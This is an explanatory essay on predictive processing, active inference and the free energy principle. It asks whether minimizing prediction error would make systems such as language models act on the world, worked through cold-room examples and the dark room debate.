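# Does minimizing prediction error push a system toward acting on the world?

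## Prediction error and the ways to reduce it

Prediction error is the difference between the input a system predicts and the input it receives. A person who expects a warm living room and finds it cold can remove the error by revising the expectation (the heating must be off today), turning the heating on, or moving to the warm kitchen.

Some influential theories of the brain treat perception, learning and action as ways of reducing prediction error. Several writers have applied this idea to artificial intelligence. They argue that because language models learn by predicting text, a capable enough language model will tend to become an agent, a system that acts on the world for the sake of the results. Whether this follows depends on which ways of reducing prediction error are available to the system.

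Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, describe two ways a system can reduce prediction error. It can change its predictions, or it can change the data it receives. Someone who is cold in the living room can change the data by turning on the heating or by moving to a warmer kitchen, but only turning on the heating changes the living room. *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) divides changes to predictions into perception, which adjusts the internal model to the present situation, and learning, which adjusts it over the long term. Friston, Thornton and Clark, in a dialogue published in 2012, also include a slower process, in which evolution or bodily development redesigns the organism so that its surroundings surprise it less.

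### Surprisal and free energy

Surprisal measures how badly a prediction failed, and is defined as minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so an event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one the model was certain of has 0. Surprisal differs from the feeling of surprise. The psychologist Lundh (2026), in a review of the textbook *Active Inference*, observes that people often welcome pleasant surprises, and Friston, Thornton and Clark describe someone who sees a pink elephant in the room. The percept astonishes the person, but it may be the one that makes the incoming light least improbable, given everything the brain has learned.

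To give a probability to an input, a system needs a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce its inputs. In the cold room example, the one hidden cause is the heating, which is either on or off. Suppose the person's model gives a probability of 0.9 to the heating being on. It also gives the room a 0.05 probability of feeling cold if the heating is on (somebody may have left a window open) and 0.8 if it is off. The probability of a cold room is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125, or 1/8, so the surprisal of finding it cold is 3 bits.

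That sum ran over two possible causes. A brain would have to run it over every possible state of its body and surroundings, which is out of reach, and free energy is the standard way round the difficulty. Write o for the observation, s for the hidden cause, p(s, o) for the generative model and q(s) for the system's current belief about the cause. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, define free energy, in continuous form, as the average under q of the logarithm of q(s)/p(s, o), and show that it splits into two parts:

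F = −log p(o) + D

The first part is surprisal. The second, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current belief q(s) and the belief that Bayes' rule would yield from the same observation. A divergence of this kind is never negative, and it is zero only when the two beliefs coincide. Hence

F ≥ −log p(o)

Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal that a system can compute from the belief and generative model it already has. It is named for its mathematical similarity to a quantity in thermodynamics, but it does not involve physical energy.

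With the numbers of the cold room, the different ways of reducing prediction error come apart:

| Situation | Room feels | Belief that the heating is on | Surprisal (bits) | Free energy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On entering, old belief still in place | cold | 0.90 | 3.00 | 3.92 |
| After revising the belief | cold | 0.36 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| After many cold visits, when the model gives the heating only even odds | cold | 0.06 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
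| Original model, after turning the heating on | warm | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

(The last row ignores the person's memory of having pressed the switch.) Revising the belief can remove only 0.92 bits, because the room is still cold and the model still gives cold rooms a probability of 1/8. To get below 3 bits, the person must either learn a different model or obtain a different observation. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) makes the general point that in perception the observations are fixed and surprisal is constant, while a system that can act can change surprisal by choosing what it will observe.

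Buckley and colleagues simulated an agent that reduces prediction error by moving. The agent is on a line next to a heat source, and its generative model encodes an expected temperature of 4, but it starts where the temperature is 20. For the first 25 time steps it cannot move. Because it weights its senses and its expectation equally, its estimate of the temperature settles between the two, and free energy falls and then levels off. Once the agent can move, it goes to where the temperature is 4, and free energy falls further. The weights are precisions, and a precision is the inverse of the variance a system expects in a prediction error. Under the simulation's simplifying assumptions, minimizing free energy amounts to minimizing squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision.

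The agent could have lowered its free energy just as well by learning to expect a temperature of 20. It did not, because its designers fixed its expectation at 4 and gave it no way to unlearn it. Active inference uses the term "prior preference" for a prediction that a system keeps despite contrary evidence, so that the world must change to match it. The theory's explanation of why organisms act instead of simply getting used to things depends almost entirely on prior preferences.

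### Three theories with one vocabulary

Predictive processing, active inference and the free energy principle make claims of considerably different scope, but they share most of their terms, and writers often conflate them.

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and uses the error to correct its picture of the world. The idea goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as unconscious inference in the 1860s. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave it a modern form in 1999 with a model of the visual cortex in which predictions travel down a hierarchy and errors travel up. Active inference extends the theory to action, proposing that organisms also move to make their predictions come true. Pezzulo and colleagues trace this extension to mid-twentieth-century cyberneticists, who described purposeful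 behaviour as setting a desired state, such as feeling warm, and then acting to shrink the gap between it and the sensed state. The neuroscientist Karl Friston combined the two ideas.

The free energy principle, also Friston's, is a claim about all systems that persist. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask "if things exist, what must they do?" and derive the answer from the statistical physics of anything that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings. They compare the principle to the principle of least action in mechanics and grant that, as a mathematical statement, it cannot be falsified. It yields a falsifiable theory only when someone commits to a particular generative model for a particular creature. In *The self-evidencing agent*, the philosopher Hohwy similarly treats predictive processing as an empirical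 hypothesis that may be true of some organisms and not others, and the free energy principle as something one works out a priori. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, keeps active inference without the principle, using standard methods from machine learning.

The free energy principle therefore helps less than it seems to in deciding whether predictors become agents. It describes everything that persists, so it cannot by itself identify which things will start to act. Extending the conclusion to language models requires something closer to active inference, which would have to be true of machines that nobody designed to work that way.

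### How language models learn and run

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it on existing text, which, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) recounts, runs to billions of words from books, encyclopedias and the internet. Suppose the text reads "the kettle began to whistle", and after the first four words the model gives "boil" a probability of 0.5 and "whistle" 0.25. The next word in the text is "whistle", so the surprisal is 2 bits. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so that "whistle" would have received a little more. It repeats this over the whole collection. The quantity it drives down is the cross-entropy loss, the average surprisal of the tokens that really came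 next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

The network this process produces is a base model. Its training belongs in the row for many cold visits in the cold room example, because the observations stay fixed and the model changes to predict them better.

Running the model differs from training it. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and gives the longer text back to the model for the next draw. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) stresses that a training step scores a single prediction, while writing a paragraph takes a chain of many predictions. The parameters ordinarily stay fixed while the model writes, and the program computes no loss because there is no original text to compare with the new one.

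Most people only use language models that have been fine-tuned, meaning that developers have trained the base model further to make it behave in a wanted way. In one kind of fine-tuning, people write or select examples of good replies, and the model learns to imitate them using the same cross-entropy loss as in base-model training. The other kind is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs, some procedure scores them (a human judgement, a second model trained to mimic such judgements, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs), and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score in reinforcement learning depends on what the model did, whereas in base-model training it depends only on how well the model predicted what somebody else had already written.

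Kenny holds that an organism must predict its future sensations in much the same way as a language model predicts text, but names a difference. The language model's predictions depend on the text so far and on the statistics of language. The organism's predictions depend on its history and also on the requirement that its future sensations be typical of the states in which it stays alive. That requirement is a prior preference, and it turns a prediction into a reason to act. Kenny's comparison therefore supports the claim that language models predict much as organisms do, but it doesn't supply the prior preference, which is the main premise needed to infer that they also have a reason to act.

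A training objective is a poor guide to what goes on inside the trained system. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues this by analogy with evolution, which selected human beings for reproduction but still produced monks who swear celibacy. The essay also cites a study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents the position in the line as a curve winding through a six-dimensional space and rotates such curves to compare them, which nobody would have guessed from the loss function. The essay is responding to people who dismiss language models as mere predictors, but its argument applies equally to the opposite mistake of concluding that a model seeks low prediction error because training lowered its error. Claims about what training rewards, what the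 trained model does, and what feedback it gets from the surrounding world each need their own evidence.

### Two grades of agency

Many definitions of agency are demanding. *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) requires actions that rest on beliefs and desires, follow rationally from a model of the world, and can be explained by those inner states. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts a definition by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel based on increasingly complex goal-directed action across several domains with little outside control. These definitions suit their purposes, but they combine properties that a pressure to predict might produce separately. For this report, it is enough to distinguish two grades of agency.

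The lower grade is steering. A system steers when it produces the outputs it does because of their effects on the world. Here, the relevant effect is making the world easier to predict or making it fit the system's predictions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides a test, counting a system as an agent if it would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice can go left or right but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If that probability drops to 0.1, a mouse that knows of the change goes left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

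If someone rewires a heater so that it cools, its thermostat will go on switching it as before, although the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training adapts to consequences and the frozen system it produces generally does not. To assess a claim that a model steers, we therefore have to ask whether the selection takes place in the running model or in the training that shaped it.

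Pursuing a goal is the higher grade. At this grade, the system's effects are also stable and specific, meaning that it brings about much the same narrow outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. Alex Flint's 2020 definition of an optimising system, which Kenton and colleagues quote, fits this grade because it describes movement "towards a small set of target configurations". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly defines agency as beginning when a system selects and revises its behaviour in relation to something it is trying to bring about, maintain or avoid.

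Whether minimizing prediction error pushes a system toward acting on the world depends on the grade of action. We should expect a push toward steering when the system's outputs can affect its later inputs and something selects those outputs by the prediction error that follows, as in Buckley and colleagues' simulated agent. These conditions do not give the system a goal in the stronger sense. Many worlds are easy to predict, including an empty one and an endlessly repetitive one, which is why critics of these theories ask why animals do not retire to a dark room. If a system heads for one particular outcome, something other than the pressure to predict must have selected that outcome, such as a prior preference or a reward during fine-tuning.

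## How a prediction becomes an action in active inference

In active inference, a system acts when it keeps a prediction that its senses contradict and has some way of changing what it senses. The smallest model that shows this has one variable, the temperature of a room. Let s be the temperature a person senses (in the formulas above, s stood for a hidden cause), m the temperature the person believes the room to have, and v the temperature the person's prior leads them to expect. Apart from constants, free energy is then

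F = ½[a(s − m)² + b(m − v)²]

where a is the precision of the senses and b the precision of the prior. The formula contains two prediction errors, one between sensation and belief and one between belief and prior, and each counts in proportion to its precision. Because the constants are missing, F = 0 means that no weighted error remains, and not that surprisal is zero.

Suppose the room feels 15 °C, the prior is 21 °C and both precisions are 1. Perception can change only m. F is lowest where the two errors pull equally hard in opposite directions, at

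m = (as + bv)/(a + b) = (15 + 21)/2 = 18

Each error is then 3 degrees, and F = ½(9 + 9) = 9. No other belief gives a lower F while the room stays at 15. Turning on the heating changes s instead of m. As the room starts to warm, F falls at a rate of a(m − s) = 3 per degree, and the belief rises with the temperature until s, m and v all equal 21 and F is 0.

If b is 0, the prior has no weight, and the belief moves to 15, the room's actual temperature. F is then 0 without any action. Warming the room cannot lower it further, so the person has no reason to get up.

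| Situation | Sensed s | Belief m | F | Fall in F per degree of warming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief still at the prior | 15 | 21 | 18 | 6 |
| After perception | 15 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| After action | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior without weight (b = 0) | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The simulated agent that moves along a line to find its expected temperature works in the same way. Buckley and colleagues compute its action by multiplying how much the action changes the sensation by how much the sensation changes free energy. If either factor is zero, the agent stays where it is. The agent needs an inverse model to supply the first factor, and the researchers built one in. They also gave it a false generative model, in which the temperature drifts to the expected value by itself. The real surroundings have no such drift, so the agent has to move for its sensations to match the model. When the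 researchers kept the agent still and made its senses far more precise than its prior, it estimated the local temperature correctly and effectively ignored the prior.

A higher b strengthens the prior's pull, but if nothing opposes the prior, even a b of 0.1 brings the room to 21, only more slowly. Whether v can change matters more. If the person gets used to the cold as fast as the heating warms the room, v and s meet at 18, and the room stops warming because no error remains. Holding a prediction firm therefore means that learning changes it much more slowly than action changes the world.

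### Predictions that move muscles

To apply to bodily movement, the theory needs a physical link between a prediction and a muscle. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, propose that reflexes provide it. They argue that the motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of what the movement will feel like through proprioception, the sense of the position and tension of one's own body. On the conventional view, the motor cortex works out which muscles have to contract and sends them commands.

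When someone is about to reach for a cup, the brain predicts the signals that the arm's muscles and joints would send if the arm were already moving towards it. The arm is still at rest, so the signals that arrive in the spinal cord differ from the prediction. Motor neurons there respond to this error by contracting muscles until the signals match the prediction. Because the movement removes the error, the error doesn't have to travel up to the brain and correct the prediction.

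The knee-jerk reflex uses the same kind of circuit. A doctor's tap on the tendon stretches the thigh muscle, stretch sensors in the muscle fire, and motor neurons contract the muscle until the sensors return to their earlier state. The tap changes the sensation while the prediction stays the same, whereas a voluntary movement starts with a change in the prediction. Kenny similarly describes hormone release as a reflex that fulfils predictions about the inside of the body.

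The evidence for this account is partly anatomical. In the visual system, connections that run up to higher areas tend to drive the neurons they reach, while connections that run down tend to modulate them. Descending connections from the motor cortex should therefore modulate their targets if they carry predictions, but drive them if they carry commands. Adams and colleagues compared the layers in which motor connections start and end, how widely they branch, and how they affect their targets. The descending ones resembled descending connections in vision in all of these except the layer in which they start.

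They also cite an experiment in which stimulating one point in a monkey's motor cortex for half a second moved its arm to a particular place, wherever the arm had started. Each starting position requires different muscle contractions, so the signal seems to specify where the arm should end up. Critics object that such stimulation is unnatural and may override the cortex's normal output. Even if the result stands, a signal can specify an outcome without predicting it. In threshold control theory, a rival account, the brain also sets the conditions under which reflexes fire, but those settings are not predictions.

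### Why the brain has to discount its senses

When the brain predicts an arm movement that has not begun, its prediction is false. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, treats such false predictions as a general feature of action in the theory. The brain could remove the error simply by revising its prediction to match the sensory evidence that the arm is at rest. Something must determine whether an error leads to a movement or to a revised prediction. Vance, in *Action Prevents Error*, calls this the action/revision problem.

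The usual answer is that the brain lowers the precision of the contrary evidence. In the temperature model, the gap between sensation and belief that remains after perception is

m − s = (v − s) × b/(a + b)

With equal precisions, the gap is 3 degrees, half of the original 6. It shrinks to 0.6 degrees if the senses are nine times as precise as the prior, and is 5.4 degrees if the prior is nine times as precise as the senses. If a reflex pushes in fixed proportion to this gap, whatever the precisions, it will push harder the less the brain trusts its senses.

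In *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) simulated an agent that expects to exert a force. They varied a parameter that sets how far sensory precision drops as the expected force grows. With the parameter at 6, the agent produced the force it expected. With the parameter at 2, the sensory evidence largely outweighed the expectation and the movement mostly failed. Over a wider range of settings, the force changed gradually and was about half its maximum where the two precisions balanced, as expected from the formula above.

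This account also explains why people can hardly tickle themselves. If the brain discounts sensation in order to move, the sensations that come with one's own movements should feel weaker. In force-matching experiments, people press on their own skin to match a force they have just felt. They press too hard, as the account predicts, and the simulation closely reproduces the size of the effect. People with schizophrenia match the force more accurately, which Brown and colleagues attribute to a failure to lower sensory precision.

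People become less sensitive even to touches that an experimenter applies during their movements, or up to 400 milliseconds before them. An older explanation, that the brain predicts the effects of its own motor commands and feels only the difference between prediction and sensation, doesn't account for this, because the brain could not have predicted those touches from its commands. There is therefore reasonable support for the idea that the brain discounts sensation, whether or not reflexes use this discounting in the way active inference requires.

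Vance doubts that shifts in precision are enough. People correct a reach while making it, so the brain has to track where the arm actually is. In active inference, the same pathway also carries the prediction of where the arm should be, and it cannot carry both at once. It would have to alternate rapidly between them, and it is unclear how the brain would retain the intended path in the meantime. Another difficulty is that patients who have lost all proprioceptive experience of a limb can still move it. Vance suggests that action prevents prediction errors from arising. That would allow predictive processing to use the motor commands of optimal control theory, in which the brain computes commands directly from the desired outcome.

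These objections count against the reflex mechanism more than against the broader idea that firm predictions guide action. On either account, the organism already has machinery that turns a mismatch, or an expected one, into movement, and a system that only predicts does not get that machinery from its prediction errors.

### Four conditions for getting from prediction to goals

The argument that prediction leads to agency depends on four conditions:

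1. Feedback: the system's outputs affect its later inputs.
2. Selection: something adjusts those outputs according to the prediction error they cause through the world.
3. Firmness: some of the system's predictions stay as they are when the evidence contradicts them.
4. Specificity: those firm predictions describe something narrower than whatever is easiest to predict.

Feedback alone does little to turn a prediction into an action. A computer that forecasts the temperature of its own room also gives off heat, so it slightly changes what it is forecasting. That warming is only a side effect unless something adjusts the computer's outputs in response to it.

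A system with both feedback and selection steers its environment. For example, a system might start with no firm predictions, learn to expect whatever temperature it usually meets, and control a heater with three settings. On the first, the temperature jumps at random between 15 and 25, so the best single prediction is 20 and the error is always 5 degrees. The other two hold the room steady at 12 and at 30. If something selects the system's outputs by the error that follows, the system will abandon the erratic setting. If someone then swaps what the settings do and the system can find this out, it will switch to a different one. It therefore passes the test that Kenton and colleagues propose for agents. But once it has adapted, 12 and 30 produce equally little error, so prediction error pushes the system to change the world without giving it a particular temperature to aim for.

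Human movement may provide a real example. When people experience a rubber hand as their own, or feel that they inhabit a virtual body, they make movements they are not aware of. *Active inference unifies intentional and conflict-resolution imperatives of motor control* (Maselli, Lanillos and Pezzulo, 2022) distinguishes these movements, which serve to resolve a conflict between the senses, from movements towards an external goal, such as grasping an object.

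To pursue a goal, a system also needs a prediction that is both firm and specific. A system with a firm prediction of 21 degrees, and a heater and cooler with a full range of settings, will bring the room to 21 from 15 or from 30, and will do so again after somebody opens a window. If the prediction isn't firm, it drifts towards the room's actual temperature, as it did for the person who ended up at 18. If it is firm but not specific, the system may have no particular temperature to aim for. For example, a firm prediction that the next temperature will equal the last one would be correct in any steady room.

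The selection can happen before the system runs. In a spinal reflex, evolution and development have already selected which muscle contracts, and the contraction normally reduces the error. If a surgeon could rewire the reflex so that the contraction increased the error, the reflex by itself would go on contracting the muscle, like the thermostat with the rewired heater. A system can therefore bring about an outcome very reliably in familiar conditions even if nothing in it checks the effects of its outputs as it runs.

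Minimizing prediction error does not by itself make predictions firm or specific. It tends to make them less firm, because revising a prediction removes an error just as well as acting does. Adams and colleagues hold that genes fix some of the priors behind movement and that most are learned during development. But critics object that theorists add whatever prior preferences they need to fit the facts. Applying the argument to a new kind of predictor requires identifying what would keep its predictions firm and what those predictions would be about.

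### Are firm predictions desires under another name?

If firm predictions are simply desires, then anyone who derives goals from prediction has assumed the goals at the start. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief that disagrees with the world should change to fit it, whereas the world should change to fit a desire.

Some advocates of predictive processing reject the distinction between beliefs and desires. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, by Yon, Heyes and Press, quotes a paper in which three of these advocates deny that what an agent wants differs in any basic way from what it predicts. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry later, and therefore expects itself to press. In *Beyond desire?*, the philosopher Clark (2019) defends a version in which desires are webs of prior beliefs and a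 single construct serves as both belief and desire. This construct is a prediction of what the agent would observe if it acted. Like a belief, it describes the consequences of an action, and given enough precision, it also brings them about, as a desire does.

Such a conditional prediction does not explain why anyone moves, as Vance argues against a similar proposal by Hohwy. "If I raised my arm, I would feel this" can be true while the arm hangs down, so there is no error for a movement to remove. To start the movement, the brain has to predict unconditionally that the arm is up, and then the action/revision problem returns.

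Yon and colleagues argue that a single state cannot be both a belief and a desire at the same time. Someone reaching for a mug has to represent both where their hand is and where they want it to be, which one state cannot do. Adjusting precision does not help, because they treat it as zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. A prediction with enough weight to work as a desire is therefore too insensitive to evidence to work as a belief. Yet people monitor and correct their reaches as they make them. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not separate the two kinds of state, but deny that this could be true of every level.

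The critics also point to addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some people with an addiction expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. A defender of the single construct could reply that the compulsion is a firm prediction about what one will do, which can coexist with a separate prediction about how the drug will feel. This reply is coherent, but it requires two kinds of prediction with different roles, which is most of what the critics are asking for.

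Learning what to want raises a further problem, which *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum) takes from the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose that the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" makes someone drink. The prediction has to resist evidence, because otherwise a long spell of thirst would count against it and the person would stop expecting to drink. But if the person learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction should change at once. Exceptions like this could be written into the prediction, but there would be no end to them. The change is easier for someone whose desires are separate from their beliefs, because they can stop wanting the water and leave their other beliefs alone.

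Junker and colleagues conclude that the literature contains two different theories. In the one they call optimistic, the agent keeps predicting that things are as it needs them to be, despite contrary evidence, and all the difficulties above apply. In the other, found in newer models, the agent scores plans partly by how close it expects them to come to the outcomes it prefers, and it stores those preferences separately from its beliefs about its surroundings. If such an agent prefers to see red but meets only blue, it learns to expect blue everywhere and still prefers red. Because this preference guides the agent's choices and survives contrary evidence, Junker and colleagues count it as a desire, even though the theory's equations represent it as a probability distribution and its advocates call it a prior belief. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, who are sympathetic to active inference, also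 argue that the theory can include desires in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022).

The one-variable model supports this reading. Both m and v are temperatures that the theory calls beliefs, but m changes with the evidence and v does not. The person's accurate sense of the cold depends on m, and whether they turn on the heating depends on v. So v functions as a desire, even if it is called a prediction. The single-construct view is right that one mathematical format can represent both m and v, but a system with accurate predictions will not necessarily have firm ones like v.

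A system might acquire firm predictions just by observing itself. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and others in which an agent starts without preferences and learns to prefer the outcomes it observes most often. It explores at first and then increasingly seeks out what has become familiar. This supports the argument from prediction to agency, since the agent ends up with a stable preference that no designer chose. But where it met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to seek the obstacles. Its preferences followed how often it had met an outcome, which is also what makes an outcome easy to predict, so they lacked specificity in the sense used here. A preference for something rare or never observed has to come from another source, such as evolution, a designer or a reward.

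## The dark room problem and its replies

If a system's predictions simply follow whatever it meets most often, it should do well in a place where nothing happens. A dark, silent room gives it almost nothing to get wrong. Yet animals do not look for such rooms and stay in them, and critics of predictive processing have built an objection on this fact, the dark room problem:

1. Animals act only to minimize prediction error.
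2. Prediction error is lowest where nothing changes, as in a dark, silent room.
3. Animals should therefore find a dark room and stay there (from 1 and 2).
4. Animals do no such thing. They forage, explore and play, and one that stayed in the room would starve.
5. So either 1 or 2 is false (from 3 and 4).

The thought behind premise 2 is older than the objection. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces it to a 1992 paper by Mumford, who compared the state the cortex strives for to Nirvana, where nothing surprises you. Mumford meant this as an observation, not a criticism.

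One reply is to give up premise 1. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, describes mixed theories, in which an animal also learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, without a model of why they do. The animal then leaves the room to seek reward. But a mixed theory loses much of the appeal of predictive processing, which was that it explained both perception and action with a single mechanism. Most defenders therefore keep premise 1 and deny premise 2. They point out that surprisal depends on the model that assigns the probabilities, and an animal's model may make darkness improbable.

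Sims argues that the objection combines several questions. One is what specifies a creature's niche, the surroundings and bodily states it seeks instead of the dark room. Another is why creatures explore and seize opportunities, since a creature that kept to the conditions it expects would seem to have no reason to do anything unusual. Sims quotes Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all their life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be a rare state for them. Sims suggests that a deeper prediction, of having food and resources, would make the person accept the ticket. This kind of answer raises the question of whether the theory has empirical content, because no behaviour could count against it if theorists may credit a creature with whatever deep predictions its behaviour seems to require.

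### The 2012 dialogue

The dialogue by Friston and colleagues contains early versions of most of the positions that later writers defended. In it Thornton, speaking as an information theorist, presents the objection as a dilemma. Someone who arrives at a football match and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch can make sense of this by deciding it is an athletics meeting, but this reduces surprisal only if their model already includes athletics. If theorists may credit an agent with any model, the agent's behaviour will minimize surprisal under one of them, and the theory becomes true by definition. If the agent has no model beyond the frequencies of its raw sensations, the theory has content but predicts very stupid behaviour, in which the agent blocks its senses or goes to the least stimulating place it can find.

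Friston replies that the objection confuses how much sensations vary with how surprising they are to a particular creature. Suppose a creature's model gives each moment a probability of 15/16 of being light and 1/16 of being dark, and these are the true proportions outside. In a room that is always dark, the sensations do not vary, so their entropy (the average surprisal under a model that matches the sensations exactly) is 0 bits. Outside, it is about 0.34 bits. But under the creature's own model, every dark moment has a surprisal of 4 bits, so the creature lowers its average surprisal from 4 bits to about 0.34 by leaving the room.

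Some animals do live in dark rooms, and Friston mentions troglophiles, cave-dwelling animals whose models evolved to suit caves. He also accepts that it is a tautology to say dark-room agents exist only where such agents can survive. He compares this to natural selection, in which creatures are here because they are fit and count as fit because they are here.

Thornton remains unconvinced, and imagines four camera robots in a football stadium. All of them minimize surprisal, but each assigns probabilities in its own way. A pink blob appears in the corner of the image:

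- A robot that models light falling on solid objects finds the blob somewhat improbable. It moves about to get a sharper view of the edge and crashes into a barrier.
- A robot whose model favours images made of blobs does nothing.
- A robot that expects every surface to have a texture wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag.
- A robot that understands football recognizes a pink elephant in the middle of the pitch and flees.

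The principle of minimizing surprisal is the same for all four, so it doesn't predict what a robot will do until someone specifies the robot's model. Clark, the philosopher in the dialogue, answers that the choice of model is less free than Thornton suggests, because robots that compute surprisal in a useless way would not survive or reproduce. Friston goes further, arguing that for any environment, a single model has the lowest average free energy.

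Clark objects that somebody first has to choose the niche and the period over which to average, and that many species share a woodland without any one of them being the optimal inhabitant. Friston replies that one could, at least in principle, rank the woodland's creatures by their average surprisal. Clark concludes that a dark room doesn't attract creatures like us, and that what now needs explaining is how we became such creatures. They do not settle whether minimizing free energy explains every important feature of such creatures.

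### Klein, and Baltieri and Buckley

Klein considers the problem serious. He thinks solutions that rely on predictive coding, the proposed brain mechanism in which only errors travel up the hierarchy, either fail to match how animals behave or require too much computation. Junker and colleagues explain the computational difficulty. An agent that represents how good each outcome is can compare its options directly, but one that has only predictions needs a conditional prediction of what it will do in every combination of circumstances, and the list of these soon becomes unmanageable.

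Klein allows that the free energy principle might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealized model that is false of real animals. Sims compares such a model to the frictionless plane in physics, which is useful although no such plane exists. Klein also disputes Friston's comparison with natural selection. A change in the environment can make an organism sterile without killing it, so an organism can continue to exist without being well adapted. Klein finds that the free energy principle explains little about reproduction, which natural selection requires.

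In the dialogue, Friston defended the principle's explanatory power on the grounds that it shows why adaptive agents must perceive. Klein agrees that they must, but remarks that Leibniz was probably the last major philosopher to deny that adaptive action needs causal contact with the world.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, use a simulated active inference agent to argue that the paradox comes mainly from assuming that agents should encode accurate models of the world. An agent with an accurate model would come to expect darkness after enough time in a dark room, and would then have no reason to leave. The objection shares this assumption with many of its targets. Baltieri and Buckley regard it as a legacy of cognitivism, the tradition that treats thinking as computation over inner representations.

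The heat-seeking agent that Buckley helped to simulate in 2017 illustrates the alternative. It moved only because its model of the temperature was false. Baltieri and Buckley's diagnosis therefore removes the paradox for agents of this kind. But if accuracy does not determine what such a model contains, something else must, and in the 2017 simulation the designers chose the model's contents.

### The 2020 exchange

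The psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), targeting the ambition to explain everything mental by a single principle. They first dismiss the reply that hunger would drive a person out of the room, because hunger is easy to predict. They quote Klein's description of lying still with closed eyes: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". They also doubt that curiosity explains every reason people leave a room, since people ride rollercoasters and read poetry without clearly improving their later predictions.

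Sun and Firestone give more weight to the reply that agents make predictions about themselves, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms". They grant that this solves the problem as stated, but they compare it to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's defence of his claim that reinforcement explains behaviour. Noam Chomsky had objected that people talk to themselves and play music in private without reward. When Skinner answered that such activities reinforce themselves, Chomsky replied that this was either false or so broad that it explained nothing. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in self-prediction. If people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds, then a prediction can be found to explain anything they do.

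Two groups of defenders replied in the same year. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argued that creatures have optimistic predictions, such as having adequate blood sugar, and keep them even during a famine. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, agreed and added that a creature minimizing error over the long run will seek information, even if leaving the dark room temporarily raises its error.

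Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, responded with a modified room. Their Homeostatic Room has a drip that supplies the right nutrients, a thermostat that keeps the temperature comfortable, and similar provision for other bodily functions. A creature that predicts only a well-regulated body should be content there, but a person would probably want to leave. Defenders could add optimistic predictions about seeing friends or going on hikes. Sun and Firestone object that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation, while a sociable person's might be a feast. In their view, calling predictions optimistic reintroduces the desires that the theory was supposed to do without.

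Klein's (2020) unpublished note on the exchange, *Predictive Processing*, adds a worry about speed. When a lion approaches, an answer that is right in the long run comes too late. If a system passes on very little information about each error, it needs many rounds of guessing and checking. If it passes on enough to identify the lion straight away, it could have sent a description of the lion instead of the error. Klein accepts that this trade-off favours prediction in some tasks, including parts of motor control and vision. But a formula that captures behaviour exactly may not describe the mechanism that produces it, and Klein thinks this is the theory's main weakness in explaining motivation.

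### What the main reply explains

Most defenders reply that a creature's model predicts food, warmth and movement, so a dark room surprises it. This explains several observations that conflict with premise 2. Species settle in different places because their models differ, so a cave-dwelling beetle can be at home in conditions a person would find unbearable. The reply also explains why sensory deprivation isn't restful for most animals, even though it removes nearly all variation from their input.

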